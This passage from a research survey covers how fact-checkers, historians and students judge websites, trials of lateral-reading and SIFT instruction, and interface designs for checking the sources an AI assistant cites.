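Students found his name fastest and fact-checkers slowest, partly because the fact-checkers spent longer on the search results. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. The searcher reads the web addresses and extracts before choosing a result, since the top one may be there only because its owner is good at getting pages ranked highly. Checker D scanned the results for nearly 20 seconds. She passed over three pages connected to Welch's organisation, a site run by a teachers' union and another site she didn't recognise. She then opened three news articles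 and Wikipedia, and used the Washington Post to confirm Welch's role. She had his name after 50 seconds.

Student 17 found the answer, Welch, in 34 seconds. He took it from the union's site, didn't comment on whose site it was, and looked no further. He was right, but naming Welch from a single questionable source earned only one point out of four. Full marks required a well-established source and a second one to confirm it. The scores for this task therefore partly measure whether people searched like fact-checkers, and a low score doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

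One historian never found Welch. Historian N went to the primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes on a court filing that didn't mention Welch.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (score out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (2 of 10 never left) | 100 seconds (9 of 25 never left) |
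| Judging minimumwage.com before the prompt (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find the firm | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

### Why the page itself misled clever readers

Historians and students trusted the College's site because it looked like a medical organisation's site. Wineburg and McGrew link this to the representativeness heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The site had an official-sounding name, a logo, no advertisements and a .org address. One student thought the .org meant a government agency might have subsidised the site, but anyone can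 register a .org address.

The list of references was especially persuasive. Seven of the ten historians commented on it, and several said they trusted the site more because the list named real journals. But four of the ten references were not to journals: one was to an online dictionary, two to Yahoo News blogs and one to an advocacy group. A row of links under an assistant's answer can reassure people in much the same way.

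Features like these are weak evidence because bad sites can easily copy them. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the pages a user opens are trustworthy, and a tidy reference list appears on 90% of the trustworthy pages and 80% of the others. By Bayes' rule, seeing the list multiplies the odds that the page is trustworthy by 0.9/0.8, which raises them from 4:1 to 4.5:1. The probability therefore rises from 80% to only about 82%.

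Now suppose a search for the organisation's name turns up a report of a hidden funder for half of the untrustworthy pages and 2% of the trustworthy ones. If the user finds such a report, the odds that the page is trustworthy become 4 × 0.02/0.5, or 0.16 to 1, and the probability falls to 14%. If she finds nothing, it rises to 89%. She learns more from the search either way, because the site's owner can't easily control what other people publish.

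### Checklists

Schools and libraries have long taught people to judge websites with checklists. The best known is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Fielding writes in *Rethinking CRAAP* that it originated at California State University, Chico, and that librarians often teach some version of it in a single session. Ouyang and Narechania used the same test to score AI assistants' references. The Hapgood blog post *Yes, digital literacy. But which one?* (2016) mentions another checklist, RADCAB, and gives typical questions, such as who runs the page, what their expertise is and whether they are biased.

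Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists train the wrong habit. Some have as many as 30 questions, and few people will spend fifteen minutes answering them for one website. More importantly, many of the questions are about things the site's owner controls, such as a named author, contact details, a list of references and correct spelling. The Employment Policies Institute had a .org address and was officially a charity. A student who ticked off these points would trust it more than a student who had never seen a checklist. Wineburg says in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* that checklist approaches "fit the web circa 2001".

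The argument is plausible, but nobody in the study had to use a checklist, so it can't show that checklists make people worse at judging sites. Some checklist questions are also good. Checker A wanted to know the answer to one of them, "Who runs this page?" She started with the "About" page, but got further because she didn't accept the site's own answer.

Vertical reading is enough when a site makes its owner's interests clear. In the original heat pump example, the firm's website clearly shows that it sells heat pumps, so the homeowner can discount the 40% figure without opening another tab. She needs lateral reading for the Home Warmth Institute because its interests aren't clear from its own site.

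### How high school students did

Stanford undergraduates are unusually able, so other young people might do worse. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave six tasks to 3,446 American high school students with a live internet connection. The students came from 16 school districts in 14 states and matched the demographic profile of the country's high school students. According to the Stanford History Education Group's summary of the study, 90% of the students received no credit on four of the six tasks.

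In one task, students had to decide whether a website about climate change was a reliable source. A basic search would reveal that fossil fuel companies had funded the organisation behind it, and Stanford News' *High school students are unprepared to judge the credibility of information* (2019) notes that the researchers reminded students they could search. Even so, 96% never learned of the connection. Students judged the site by its appearance, domain ending, "About" page and the amount of information on it.

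In another task, students watched an anonymous Facebook video of people stuffing ballot boxes, supposedly in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage came from Russia. Of the students, 52% called it "strong evidence" of voter fraud in the United States, and only three tracked down the source. In a third task, two-thirds couldn't tell news stories from advertisements on the homepage of Slate, an online magazine, although the advertisements were labeled "Sponsored Content". Students also had to compare a page of text from a National Rifle Association brochure with a Wikipedia article as starting points for research on gun control.

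The 96% figure may include students who rightly distrusted the climate website but gave a poor reason, such as its old-fashioned design. The News Literacy Project's *Study* explains that the lowest of three ratings covered both wrong answers and answers that relied on irrelevant strategies. Fewer than 2% of answers to this task earned the top rating. Some students may also have made little effort on a test given by outside researchers, but a homeowner checking an assistant's sources may not make much effort either.

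### Whether the results apply to the general public

Wineburg and McGrew's study is clear evidence that lateral reading can work, but weaker evidence of how ordinary users would fare. Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample". There were only ten fact-checkers and ten historians, so one or two unusual people could change a group's average a lot. Two historians, for example, read laterally and judged the sites about as well as the fact-checkers.

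The fact-checkers also had years of practice at very similar tasks. They knew which news outlets and reference sites to trust, so they could use a page of search results quickly. Someone who copied them without this knowledge might leave the original page just as fast and then trust the wrong site. The websites all dealt with American social and political questions, where organisations often disguise their interests and journalists often expose them. By contrast, a small company's page about boiler maintenance may have no coverage elsewhere. None of the tasks involved an AI-written answer.

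There is less research on ordinary adults than on students. In *Civic Online Reasoning Among Adults*, Guath and Nygren (2022) tested 1,222 Swedish adults and found that those with more education, and those who evaluated sources at work, were better at judging digital news. But the survey didn't encourage participants to search online, so it can't show whether they would have read laterally.

Few adults read laterally without help. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) asked UK adults to rate the scientific validity of a Facebook-style post and told them they could leave the page to look for information. Without extra encouragement, the typical participant spent 33 seconds on the post. One group first saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading and click restraint. Even in that group, only 20% reported using both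 techniques when they didn't know the source, and 6.7% when the source was generally trusted. Some of those who reported using them had never left the page.

Part of the problem is motivation. In a second experiment, with unfamiliar sources, Panizza and colleagues offered some participants double pay for a correct judgment. The share who judged the post correctly rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, although nobody had taught this group any technique.

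Searching online can even make people's judgments worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, and some were encouraged or required to search online. Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the last. In the second experiment, participants judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false or misleading.

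What people typed probably explains this. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it finds other sites repeating the same story. The fact-checkers avoided this problem in the first two tasks by searching for the organisation rather than the claim.

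Searching can also make people more skeptical of misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers doubted the videos from the start, which may have helped them search well. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching often made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sources, so searching may increase belief in false articles partly because people believe a story more when they see it repeated.

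### When an assistant has chosen the page

Lateral reading works the same way on pages that an assistant cites. The homeowner can leave the Home Warmth Institute's site, search for its name and see who funds it. She should search for the name rather than the assistant's sentence about heat pumps, which could bring up other pages making the same claim. If the publisher is well known, she can skip the search. But if an answer cites ten unfamiliar sites, checking them all would take about 20 minutes even at two minutes each, roughly the pace of Checkers A and C.

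Lateral reading also covers only one step of the check. Checker A could judge minimumwage.com quickly because she barely read the article, but a user who wants to know whether a source supports an assistant's claim has to read the relevant passage closely. If the site is unfamiliar, it makes sense to look up the publisher first, so the user doesn't study a passage from a source they would then dismiss.

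Click restraint is harder to transfer because the assistant has already chosen the source. Before opening anything, Checker D could see from the results page that Welch's organisation and a teachers' union were competing for her attention, and that several newspapers had covered the case. A user who clicks a citation usually sees one page and not the alternatives the assistant passed over. When GPT-5.6 Luna cited the outdated PayPal article, for instance, its search had returned 18 results.

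The missing alternatives matter even when the cited page is written honestly. If the homeowner had seen the installer's article in a list beside a government energy agency's page and a consumer group's test, she would have known better evidence was available. With only the installer's page, she can't tell whether the assistant chose it over those sources or found nothing else. She would have to run the search herself to see what else was available. Wineburg and McGrew describe earlier research in which students assumed a page was reliable because Google ranked it highly. A user could easily make the same assumption about a page because an assistant cited it.

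## Whether ordinary users can be taught to judge sources

A few hours of lessons can get many students to look up an unfamiliar source when a test asks them to judge one. Even then, they typically earn only about half the available points, and there is much less evidence that they look up sources when nobody asks them to.

### What the lessons teach

Two well-known teaching programmes draw on the study in which fact-checkers outperformed historians and students. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, designed one of them, a routine called SIFT. Willison (2025), in *The SIFT method*, explains its early steps. The full routine is:

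1. Stop, and notice any emotional reaction to the headline before reading further or sharing.
2. Investigate the source by checking what others say about it.
3. Find better coverage of the same claim.
4. Trace the claim, quotation or photo back to its original context.

Each step comes with quick techniques. For example, to find out who runs a website, students type its address into Google followed by the word "wikipedia". In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes trying such techniques on hundreds of examples and cutting every step he could. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* (Caulfield, 2026), he argues that students judge sources reasonably well once they know something about them, and that they mostly go wrong because they never gather that information.

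Wineburg's group at Stanford, now called the Digital Inquiry Group, created the other programme, Civic Online Reasoning. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) describes one of its lessons. The teacher shows the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and points out features that might look suspicious, such as the .com address, the plain design and the red tabs asking for money. Students then look up the foundation and find that it is a well-respected charity.

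Next, the teacher displays a tweet that includes a specific fact and a link. It is by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with over 280,000 followers. When students look him up, they find that he sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned his company three times about illegal claims for its products. The two examples show students that a page's appearance can make it seem more or less reliable than it is.

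### A trial in college civics courses

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed results. Four instructors at a public university in the United States each taught an early version of SIFT in some sections of a civics course and the usual material in others. The 136 students who learned the routine had six class sessions on it and three online assignments. The other 94 students were the control group.

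All the students took a test before the lessons and another about two weeks after they ended. Each test had four items: a photo, a message from an interest group, a health article and a news story. Students rated how much they trusted each one and explained why. Some of the strange items were true, including a story about a school district that armed its students with rocks, so a student who distrusted everything would have done badly.

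An answer earned 1 point for reacting to the content, 2 for showing an intention to investigate, 3 for searching but reaching the wrong conclusion, and 4 for searching and reaching the right one. The average score rose from 1.21 to 2.22 among students who had the lessons, while the control group's fell from 1.22 to 1.15.

The answers were very uneven, so the average of 2.22 doesn't mean that the typical student had become halfway competent. About 28% of answers earned full marks, compared with under 1% in the control group. The rest averaged only about 1.5, and many of them still did little more than react to the page. Of the students who had the lessons, 39% solved none of the items. They did best on the news story, where 44% earned full marks, and worst on the interest group's message, where 14% did. That message is the item most like the Home Warmth Institute, because the student has to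 consider who is speaking and what they want.

The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the scoring may exaggerate it. The researchers scored what students wrote, so a student who searched without mentioning it would have got a low score. The lessons on searching may have made students more likely to mention their searches. The instructor also mattered, since one instructor's students did significantly better than another's.

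Brodsky and colleagues also found that students' accounts of their own habits were unreliable. Before the lessons, students said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often" when looking for information for school, but only 7% solved even one of the four items that way.

### Other trials

Wineburg and colleagues ran their trial in a government course required by their partner school district. Teachers gave 271 students six lessons over three months, while 228 others followed the usual curriculum. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the students who had the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points.

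Scoring half the points doesn't mean that these students could correctly judge half of the websites they came across, because some of the six tasks didn't require them to leave the page. In one, they had to explain why an article about young people's spending might be untrustworthy, and the page itself stated that Bank of America had presented it. The strength of the comparison is also a little unclear. Andrews calls the trial a randomised experiment, but the researchers' own summary describes a matched control group, which is weaker evidence because matched groups can differ in ways nobody measured.

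Three other projects taught larger groups or used less class time. Breakstone and colleagues (2021) put four one-hour modules into an online college course. Wineburg's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) describes a shorter set of modules in an American government course at Georgia State University. *The Evidence* reports on a programme that CIVIX, a Canadian charity, runs for students in grades 7 to 12.

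| Trial | Students taught | Teaching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| College civics course | 136, plus 94 controls | Six class sessions | Average score rose from 1.21 to 2.22 out of 4 |
| High school government course | 271, plus 228 controls | Six 50-minute lessons | Scores doubled, to half of the possible points |
| Online college course | 87 | Four one-hour modules | Students who read laterally rose from 3 to 67 |
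| Georgia State University | 3,488 | 150 minutes of modules | Scores rose by 18% |
| Canadian schools | 2,324 | CIVIX's CTRL-F programme | Use of lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% |

The accounts of the Georgia State and Canadian projects don't mention a control group, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the test or from other classes. This is a bigger concern for the 18% gain at Georgia State than for the sharp rise in Canada. Wineburg also doesn't say whether the 18% is in percentage points or relative to the original score.

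The people who created the lessons helped test most of them. Caulfield co-wrote the paper on the civics trial, and Wineburg's group evaluated its own curriculum with funding from Google's charitable arm. CIVIX brought in outside evaluators. Independent trials would be more convincing, but the results so far consistently show some improvement.

The amount of teaching probably matters. Caulfield writes that the best SIFT courses he has seen took about seven hours and included a lot of practice, although he has also seen strong results from two 45-minute sessions. He dismisses studies that show people a SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes and then measure the effect. Few of the UK adults who saw Panizza and colleagues' pop-up fully followed its advice, which fits this view.

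### From a test to a habit

A student who can check a source during a test may not think to do so at home. In the civics trial, students had to say how much they trusted each item, and each was labelled with its type, such as "fake news". An assistant's answer comes with no such warning. But students got credit just for completing the test, so some may have made less effort than they would for a decision that mattered to them.

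Only the Canadian project reports a delayed test. Six weeks after the programme ended, CIVIX found no decline in students' use of lateral reading. This is good evidence that they remembered the technique, but a test doesn't show whether they use it in everyday life. CIVIX also quotes a teacher whose students had, on their own, debunked claims from TikTok and some that their parents had seen on Facebook. Brodsky and colleagues list use outside the classroom as a question for future research.

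In a study described in Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers*, lessons made middle school students more likely to open a new tab and look up an unfamiliar site, but the students continued to use novice strategies too.

Better judgment also helps little if people rarely look at sources. Suppose that trained users still open a given link only 2% of the time, and that they judge an untrustworthy source correctly as often as the civics students earned full marks. They would then recognise

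0.02 × 0.28 ≈ 0.6%

of the untrustworthy sources that an assistant cites. The lessons might also make people look at sources more often, which would raise this figure, but the trials didn't measure that. A researcher could find out by recording students' browsing for a few months after the course and comparing it with that of students who had not taken it.

Most adults have also left school, so no teacher can require them to attend six lessons. Those who volunteer for a course on judging sources are probably already more careful than average.

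### When searching makes people more gullible

The five experiments by Aslett and colleagues suggest that a habit of searching can even do harm if people search badly. The researchers used popular articles, and a panel of professional fact-checkers decided which were true. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of "true" ratings.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
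|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but only articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with searching required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The effect was about as large months later, after fact-checkers had time to publish corrections. Together, the two columns suggest that searching made people more willing to believe what they read, without clearly improving their ability to tell true from false.

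Poor search results explain part of the effect. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. The increase in belief was concentrated among people with poor results. Those who saw only highly rated sites were about as likely to believe the false article as people who had not searched. People's results depended partly on what they typed, so this comparison is not a clean experiment.

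Pasting in a headline or web address often produced bad results, but people did this in only about 9% of searches. Roughly three-quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site used other words. Telling people not to paste headlines would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The effect may not be robust, because the fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

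In Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi said that the result provided evidence for what many in the field had been theorising. She added that people often assume somebody has vetted the top search results. Aslett responded to the result by recommending lateral reading, according to UCF's *Doing Your Own Online Fact-checking May Not Be as Effective*.

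That recommendation makes sense because Aslett and colleagues tested telling people to search, not teaching them how. A trained reader who came across the article about an "engineered famine" would first look up the site that published it. If she then searched for the claim, she would leave out the word "engineered". People with better digital literacy were already less likely to paste a headline into a search engine, which gives some reason to think teaching would help.

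SIFT's third step, finding better coverage, involves searching for the claim, so it could go wrong in the way Aslett and colleagues describe. Caulfield responds that teachers have to show students how to choose search terms from a headline. Students also learn to notice when coverage is missing. According to Project Information Literacy's *Information Literacy for Mortals*, a story that would normally attract wide coverage may not be what it seems if no other reliable outlet is reporting it. Untrained searchers may overlook this clue, which could be why even good search results did not make them more sceptical.

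The trials of lateral reading are therefore consistent with the experiments on searching, but they don't show that training would have protected the people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test that directly by giving trained and untrained people the same false articles and recording what they search for.

### When the search returns an AI answer

Fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study searched the web and chose from a list of results. Someone who looks up a source today may instead get an AI-written summary or ask a chatbot. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranked highly where the press is less free, such as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where people trust the news less, such as in Hungary and Romania.

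An assistant can be very useful for this. If the homeowner asks who funds the Home Warmth Institute, it may find a newspaper investigation she would not have thought to look for. But it may also retrieve the institute's "About" page and repeat the claim that the institute is an independent research body. Historian K had the same problem with minimumwage.com, but she could see where each of her search results came from. An assistant may combine its results into one confidently worded paragraph.

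Asking a second assistant helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two assistants gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time and both will be right 81% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that the second assistant finds the same pages as the first and repeats 60% of its mistakes. Both will then be wrong 6% of the time and right 86% of the time, so the chance that they are wrong when they agree is

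0.06 / (0.06 + 0.86) ≈ 6.5%

The second opinion has reduced the risk from 10% to 6.5%, although the user may feel almost certain. Opening a newspaper article that neither assistant relied on could reduce the risk much more.

The same assistant may also give different answers to the same question. Willison (2025) describes an example from Caulfield in which Google's AI Mode usually handled a piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally presented it as true. Caulfield addressed this with a follow-up question, asking for the evidence for and against the claim that a photo showed a woman called Shirley Slade. The answer first called the evidence on both sides compelling, then firmly concluded that the photo was fake. The follow-up worked in this case, but it depended on the user already having enough doubt to ask.

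### Pages planted for searchers and assistants

Aslett and colleagues describe low-quality publishers that try to control what a search finds by repeating distinctive phrases and encouraging readers to search for them. These publishers also reuse one another's stories, which makes a claim look independently confirmed. False stories can easily fill what researchers call a "data void", a topic with little reliable information online.

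An assistant that searches the web can also retrieve these pages, especially if it copies the distinctive phrase from the user's question into its search. A publisher who writes for assistants doesn't need human readers. For instance, heat pump manufacturers could set up ten websites that all describe the Home Warmth Institute as a respected authority. A fact-checker who saw the sites in a list of search results might notice that she had never heard of any of them. An assistant could instead tell the user that the institute has a good reputation and link to all ten sites, which would make the claim look well supported.

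Lateral reading can still work against a network like this, but the reader has to count independent publishers rather than pages. Ten sites that repeat one press release count as one source. She also needs to find at least one publisher she has some reason to trust. This is hardest on obscure topics, where a few planted pages may be most of what she can find.

### Lessons on checking AI answers

Caulfield has drafted a version of SIFT for people who use AI to search. He expects most of the links people encounter to come from AI systems soon, and thinks that users should learn to get better links from an assistant instead of checking every one it offers. The new routine has four steps:

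1. Stop, and put the claim into the assistant without worrying about the perfect wording.
2. Investigate the evidence by asking follow-up questions, such as what the evidence is for and against the claim.
3. Find better sources by asking for the kind that suits the question, such as academic or recent ones, and for information about any that are unfamiliar.
4. Track it down by opening the sources and checking that the assistant has presented them accurately.

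The last step matters most for catching a bad citation, because the other three mostly rely on the assistant. It also has users compare the claim closely with the source, which lessons on lateral reading largely leave out.

In one of Caulfield's class exercises, participants investigate a news story about research on chocolate and memory. They follow a link from the AI answer to a news site and from there to the original paper, whose highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. They then ask the assistant for a table that sets the evidence against possible rebuttals. One such table included the possibility that the flavanols' bitter taste had caused some of the effects. Participants discuss which evidence they find convincing and what they would look into further.

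Caulfield's *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* says readers can stop after asking the assistant for evidence on both sides of a claim, and suggests going further when they plan to share the claim, have something at stake or feel strongly about it. This makes the routine more realistic for busy people. But someone who stops there has compared the assistant's answer only with more of its own answers, and would miss an error that appears in all of them.

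Caulfield calls the routine a draft and writes that he wishes he had the resources to test it. In Digital Inquiry Group's lesson plan *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and use lateral reading to investigate the chatbots' claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results* is a 60-minute lesson plan on evaluating AI answers for accuracy. Neither lesson plan is a trial, so they are not evidence that students learn to catch more errors.

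The trials described above tested students on websites, posts, photos and videos, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to an AI assistant's answers. Looking up an unfamiliar publisher should carry over best, because the method is the same wherever the link came from. Knowing when to look one up may be harder, because AI makes even fabricated information feel persuasive, as Wineburg and Ziv point out in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation*. A good test would give trained and untrained students AI answers, some citing untrustworthy sources and some citing reliable sources that don't support the claim. It would then measure how many of each kind the students catch without a reminder to check.

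## Interfaces and tools that make checking easier

Lessons on judging sources take hours and reach only the people who attend them, but a developer can change how an assistant displays its evidence for every user at once. Experiments show that some displays get people to look at far more evidence. Most of these experiments didn't test whether people then catch more errors, so there is much less proof of that. Software that compares claims with their sources catches most bad citations but also rejects many good ones.

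The designs below are ordered by how much work they remove, from least to most. All of them leave the user to take the last step, which is changing her mind.

| Design | What it shortens | What else it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Link that lands on the passage | Finding the passage | Noticing and opening the link, comparing, judging the source |
| Quote shown on hovering | Opening the source, finding the passage | Comparing, judging the source, asking what surrounds the quote |
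| Evidence for and against beside the claim | Opening, finding, part of the comparison | Weighing the evidence, judging the sources |
| Button that runs a check | Opening, finding, comparing | Deciding to press it, judging the source |
| Automatic verdict | The same, with no button to press | Judging the source, deciding whether to believe the verdict |

### Links that land on the passage and quotes on hover

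Some links make the browser open a page at a particular phrase and highlight it. Such a link would take the homeowner to the sentence about insulation, two-thirds of the way down the heat pump article, with the rest of the paragraph in view. This would save her from searching 3,000 words, but only if she clicked. In the earlier example, users open a given link 2% of the time. If they always found the passage, the share of errors they catch would rise only from 1.3% to about 1.5%. The gain would be larger if easier checking led more people to click.

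A quote that appears when she hovers over the citation could help more, because she wouldn't have to leave the answer. If she read the quotes for 20% of the claims and succeeded at each of the three remaining steps 90% of the time, she would catch 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 15%, of the errors. The 20% is invented, but participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* did tend to prefer designs with excerpts from the source. One liked that a quote shows "exactly which part was taken from the source".

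*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested whether the way a chatbot displays its sources changes what people do. The researchers asked 372 US adults to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four sources. Each person was randomly given one of four displays, which all showed the same title, website name and short extract for each source.

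| Display | Where the source details appeared | Sources opened | Total time reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Hidden until the user expanded a list | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | On resting the cursor on a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Listed under each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Always visible, level with the citation | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The chatbot gave each person about 26 citations on average, so people with the collapsible list opened about 17% of them and people with hover cards opened about 5%. People with hover cards seem to have read the preview instead of the source. That saves time when the preview contains the relevant sentence, but the homeowner would learn little from an extract from the top of the article.

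The display had no significant effect on trust. It may have affected the essays, which an AI scored for critical thinking. With few citations, people with the sidebar did worse than people with the collapsible list, but they did relatively better as the chatbot gave more citations. The published estimates imply that the two groups would score equally at roughly 20 citations per session. This evidence is fairly weak, because the number of citations depended partly on what people asked, and the researchers tested many outcomes. They also required everyone to cite sources and planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't show which display helps people notice a bad citation.

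### Whether a quote can mislead

A quotation can be genuine without fully supporting the claim it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines, asking them to back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 Mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Nearly all the other quotations supported part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation recommended discussing the aspirin but didn't specify when to start it.

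The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims were therefore sound, but Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little. A reader who compared the aspirin claim with its quotation could see that the quotation didn't mention the 12 weeks, but she couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 5 had invented that detail or left it out of the quotation.

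Some quotations conflicted with the claim more subtly. A few claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

A quotation that omits context is more dangerous, because the reader can't see that anything is missing. An assistant could support its claim about heat pumps with the words "cut their bills by up to 40%", copied exactly from the installer's article. The homeowner might notice "up to", but she couldn't learn from the quotation that these customers had insulated their homes first. Software that only checks whether the words appear on the page would miss the problem. We can't tell from the study how often this happens, because the AI judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. Menick and colleagues had raised the same concern about GopherCite's quotes.

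A display can reduce this risk by showing the sentences on either side of the quotation and linking to the passage in the source. Readers still have to look at this context, though, and the hover-card results in He and Liu's experiment suggest that many people stop at the preview.

### Evidence for and against the claim

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a display that unfolds a citation in stages. It works on answers about scientific research:

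1. The reader clicks a sentence in the answer, and the software splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, coloured bars show how many excerpts support it and how many contradict it. The bars also separate excerpts that report evidence directly from excerpts that cite another paper for it.
3. The reader opens the excerpts, which come from all the sources cited in the answer.
4. A button opens the paper at the highlighted excerpt, with a short AI-written explanation beside it.
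5. If the excerpt cites another paper, the reader can expand it to see what that paper found.

The last stage deals with sources that repeat a claim from somewhere else. These are common, and a reader who opens one finds only another citation.

The researchers tested the display on 15 students (nine doctoral, five medical and one master's). Each student spent ten minutes on one claim with the new display and ten minutes on another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers. The researchers had loaded the same papers into both tools. One claim was about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences, and the other was about whether ChatGPT makes ideas less diverse. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence, and a grader scored the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the student had used for each.

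The rewritten claims averaged 4.00 overall with the new display and 2.87 with ChatDOC. They also scored higher for factual correctness (4.13 against 3.07) and faithfulness to the evidence (4.00 against 2.87). These differences were larger than the typical spread between students. Students opened a median of 20 excerpts in their source papers with the new display, compared with two papers in ChatDOC. One student said scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

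Students also recalled more of the evidence, answering 51% of the memory questions correctly compared with 17%. That comparison favours the new display because the researchers chose the questions from evidence it had shown. They also asked students how well the evidence justified each claim, which is close to what a user checking a citation has to decide, but did not report the answers.

Ordinary users would probably gain less. Almost all these students had read more than 20 scientific papers, and the researchers had told them to spend ten minutes on a single claim. The software was also too slow for a real assistant, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. An expert who reviewed the 113 excerpts agreed with all the "contradicting" labels, but many of the excerpts labeled "supporting" were on the subject but didn't support the claim.

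The display also uses only the sources the answer cites. If an assistant cited five pages from heat pump manufacturers, the homeowner might see a long bar of supporting evidence and no contradictions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that a future version could search for evidence on all sides before drawing the bars.

### A button that runs a check

A button can make the comparison for the user, but she has to press it. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were helping to try out an AI health assistant. Each person picked a prompt from a list, and the chatbot replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

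The researchers randomly gave participants one of four versions of the chatbot. One had no check, one had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a button people could press to see whether evidence backed the reply, and one had a button they had to press before continuing. The researchers also varied the chatbot's style, and people found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

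*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. When pressing was optional, nearly half did so, a far larger share than open cited sources in browsing logs. One press takes less effort than reading a page, but these people were also testing a new product and had just read a strange medical claim, which may have made them more likely to check.

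The result for the optional button may partly reflect who chose to press it. Suppose half of the participants are sceptics who would rate the reply 3 out of 7 whether or not they pressed the button, and the other half are trusting people who would rate it 5 either way. If only the sceptics press it, the average rating is 3 among those who pressed and 5 among the rest. Pressing the button would then appear to lower trust by two points, even though it changed nobody's rating.

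The compulsory button removes this problem because trusting people have to press it too. In the example, the group without a button averages 4. If a group forced to press averages less, the button must have caused the difference, since the researchers decided at random who got it. McVerry doesn't give separate results for the two buttons, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains when nobody can choose. Even if the average clearly drops, the result of the check may have persuaded people, or being forced to run one may have made them suspicious.

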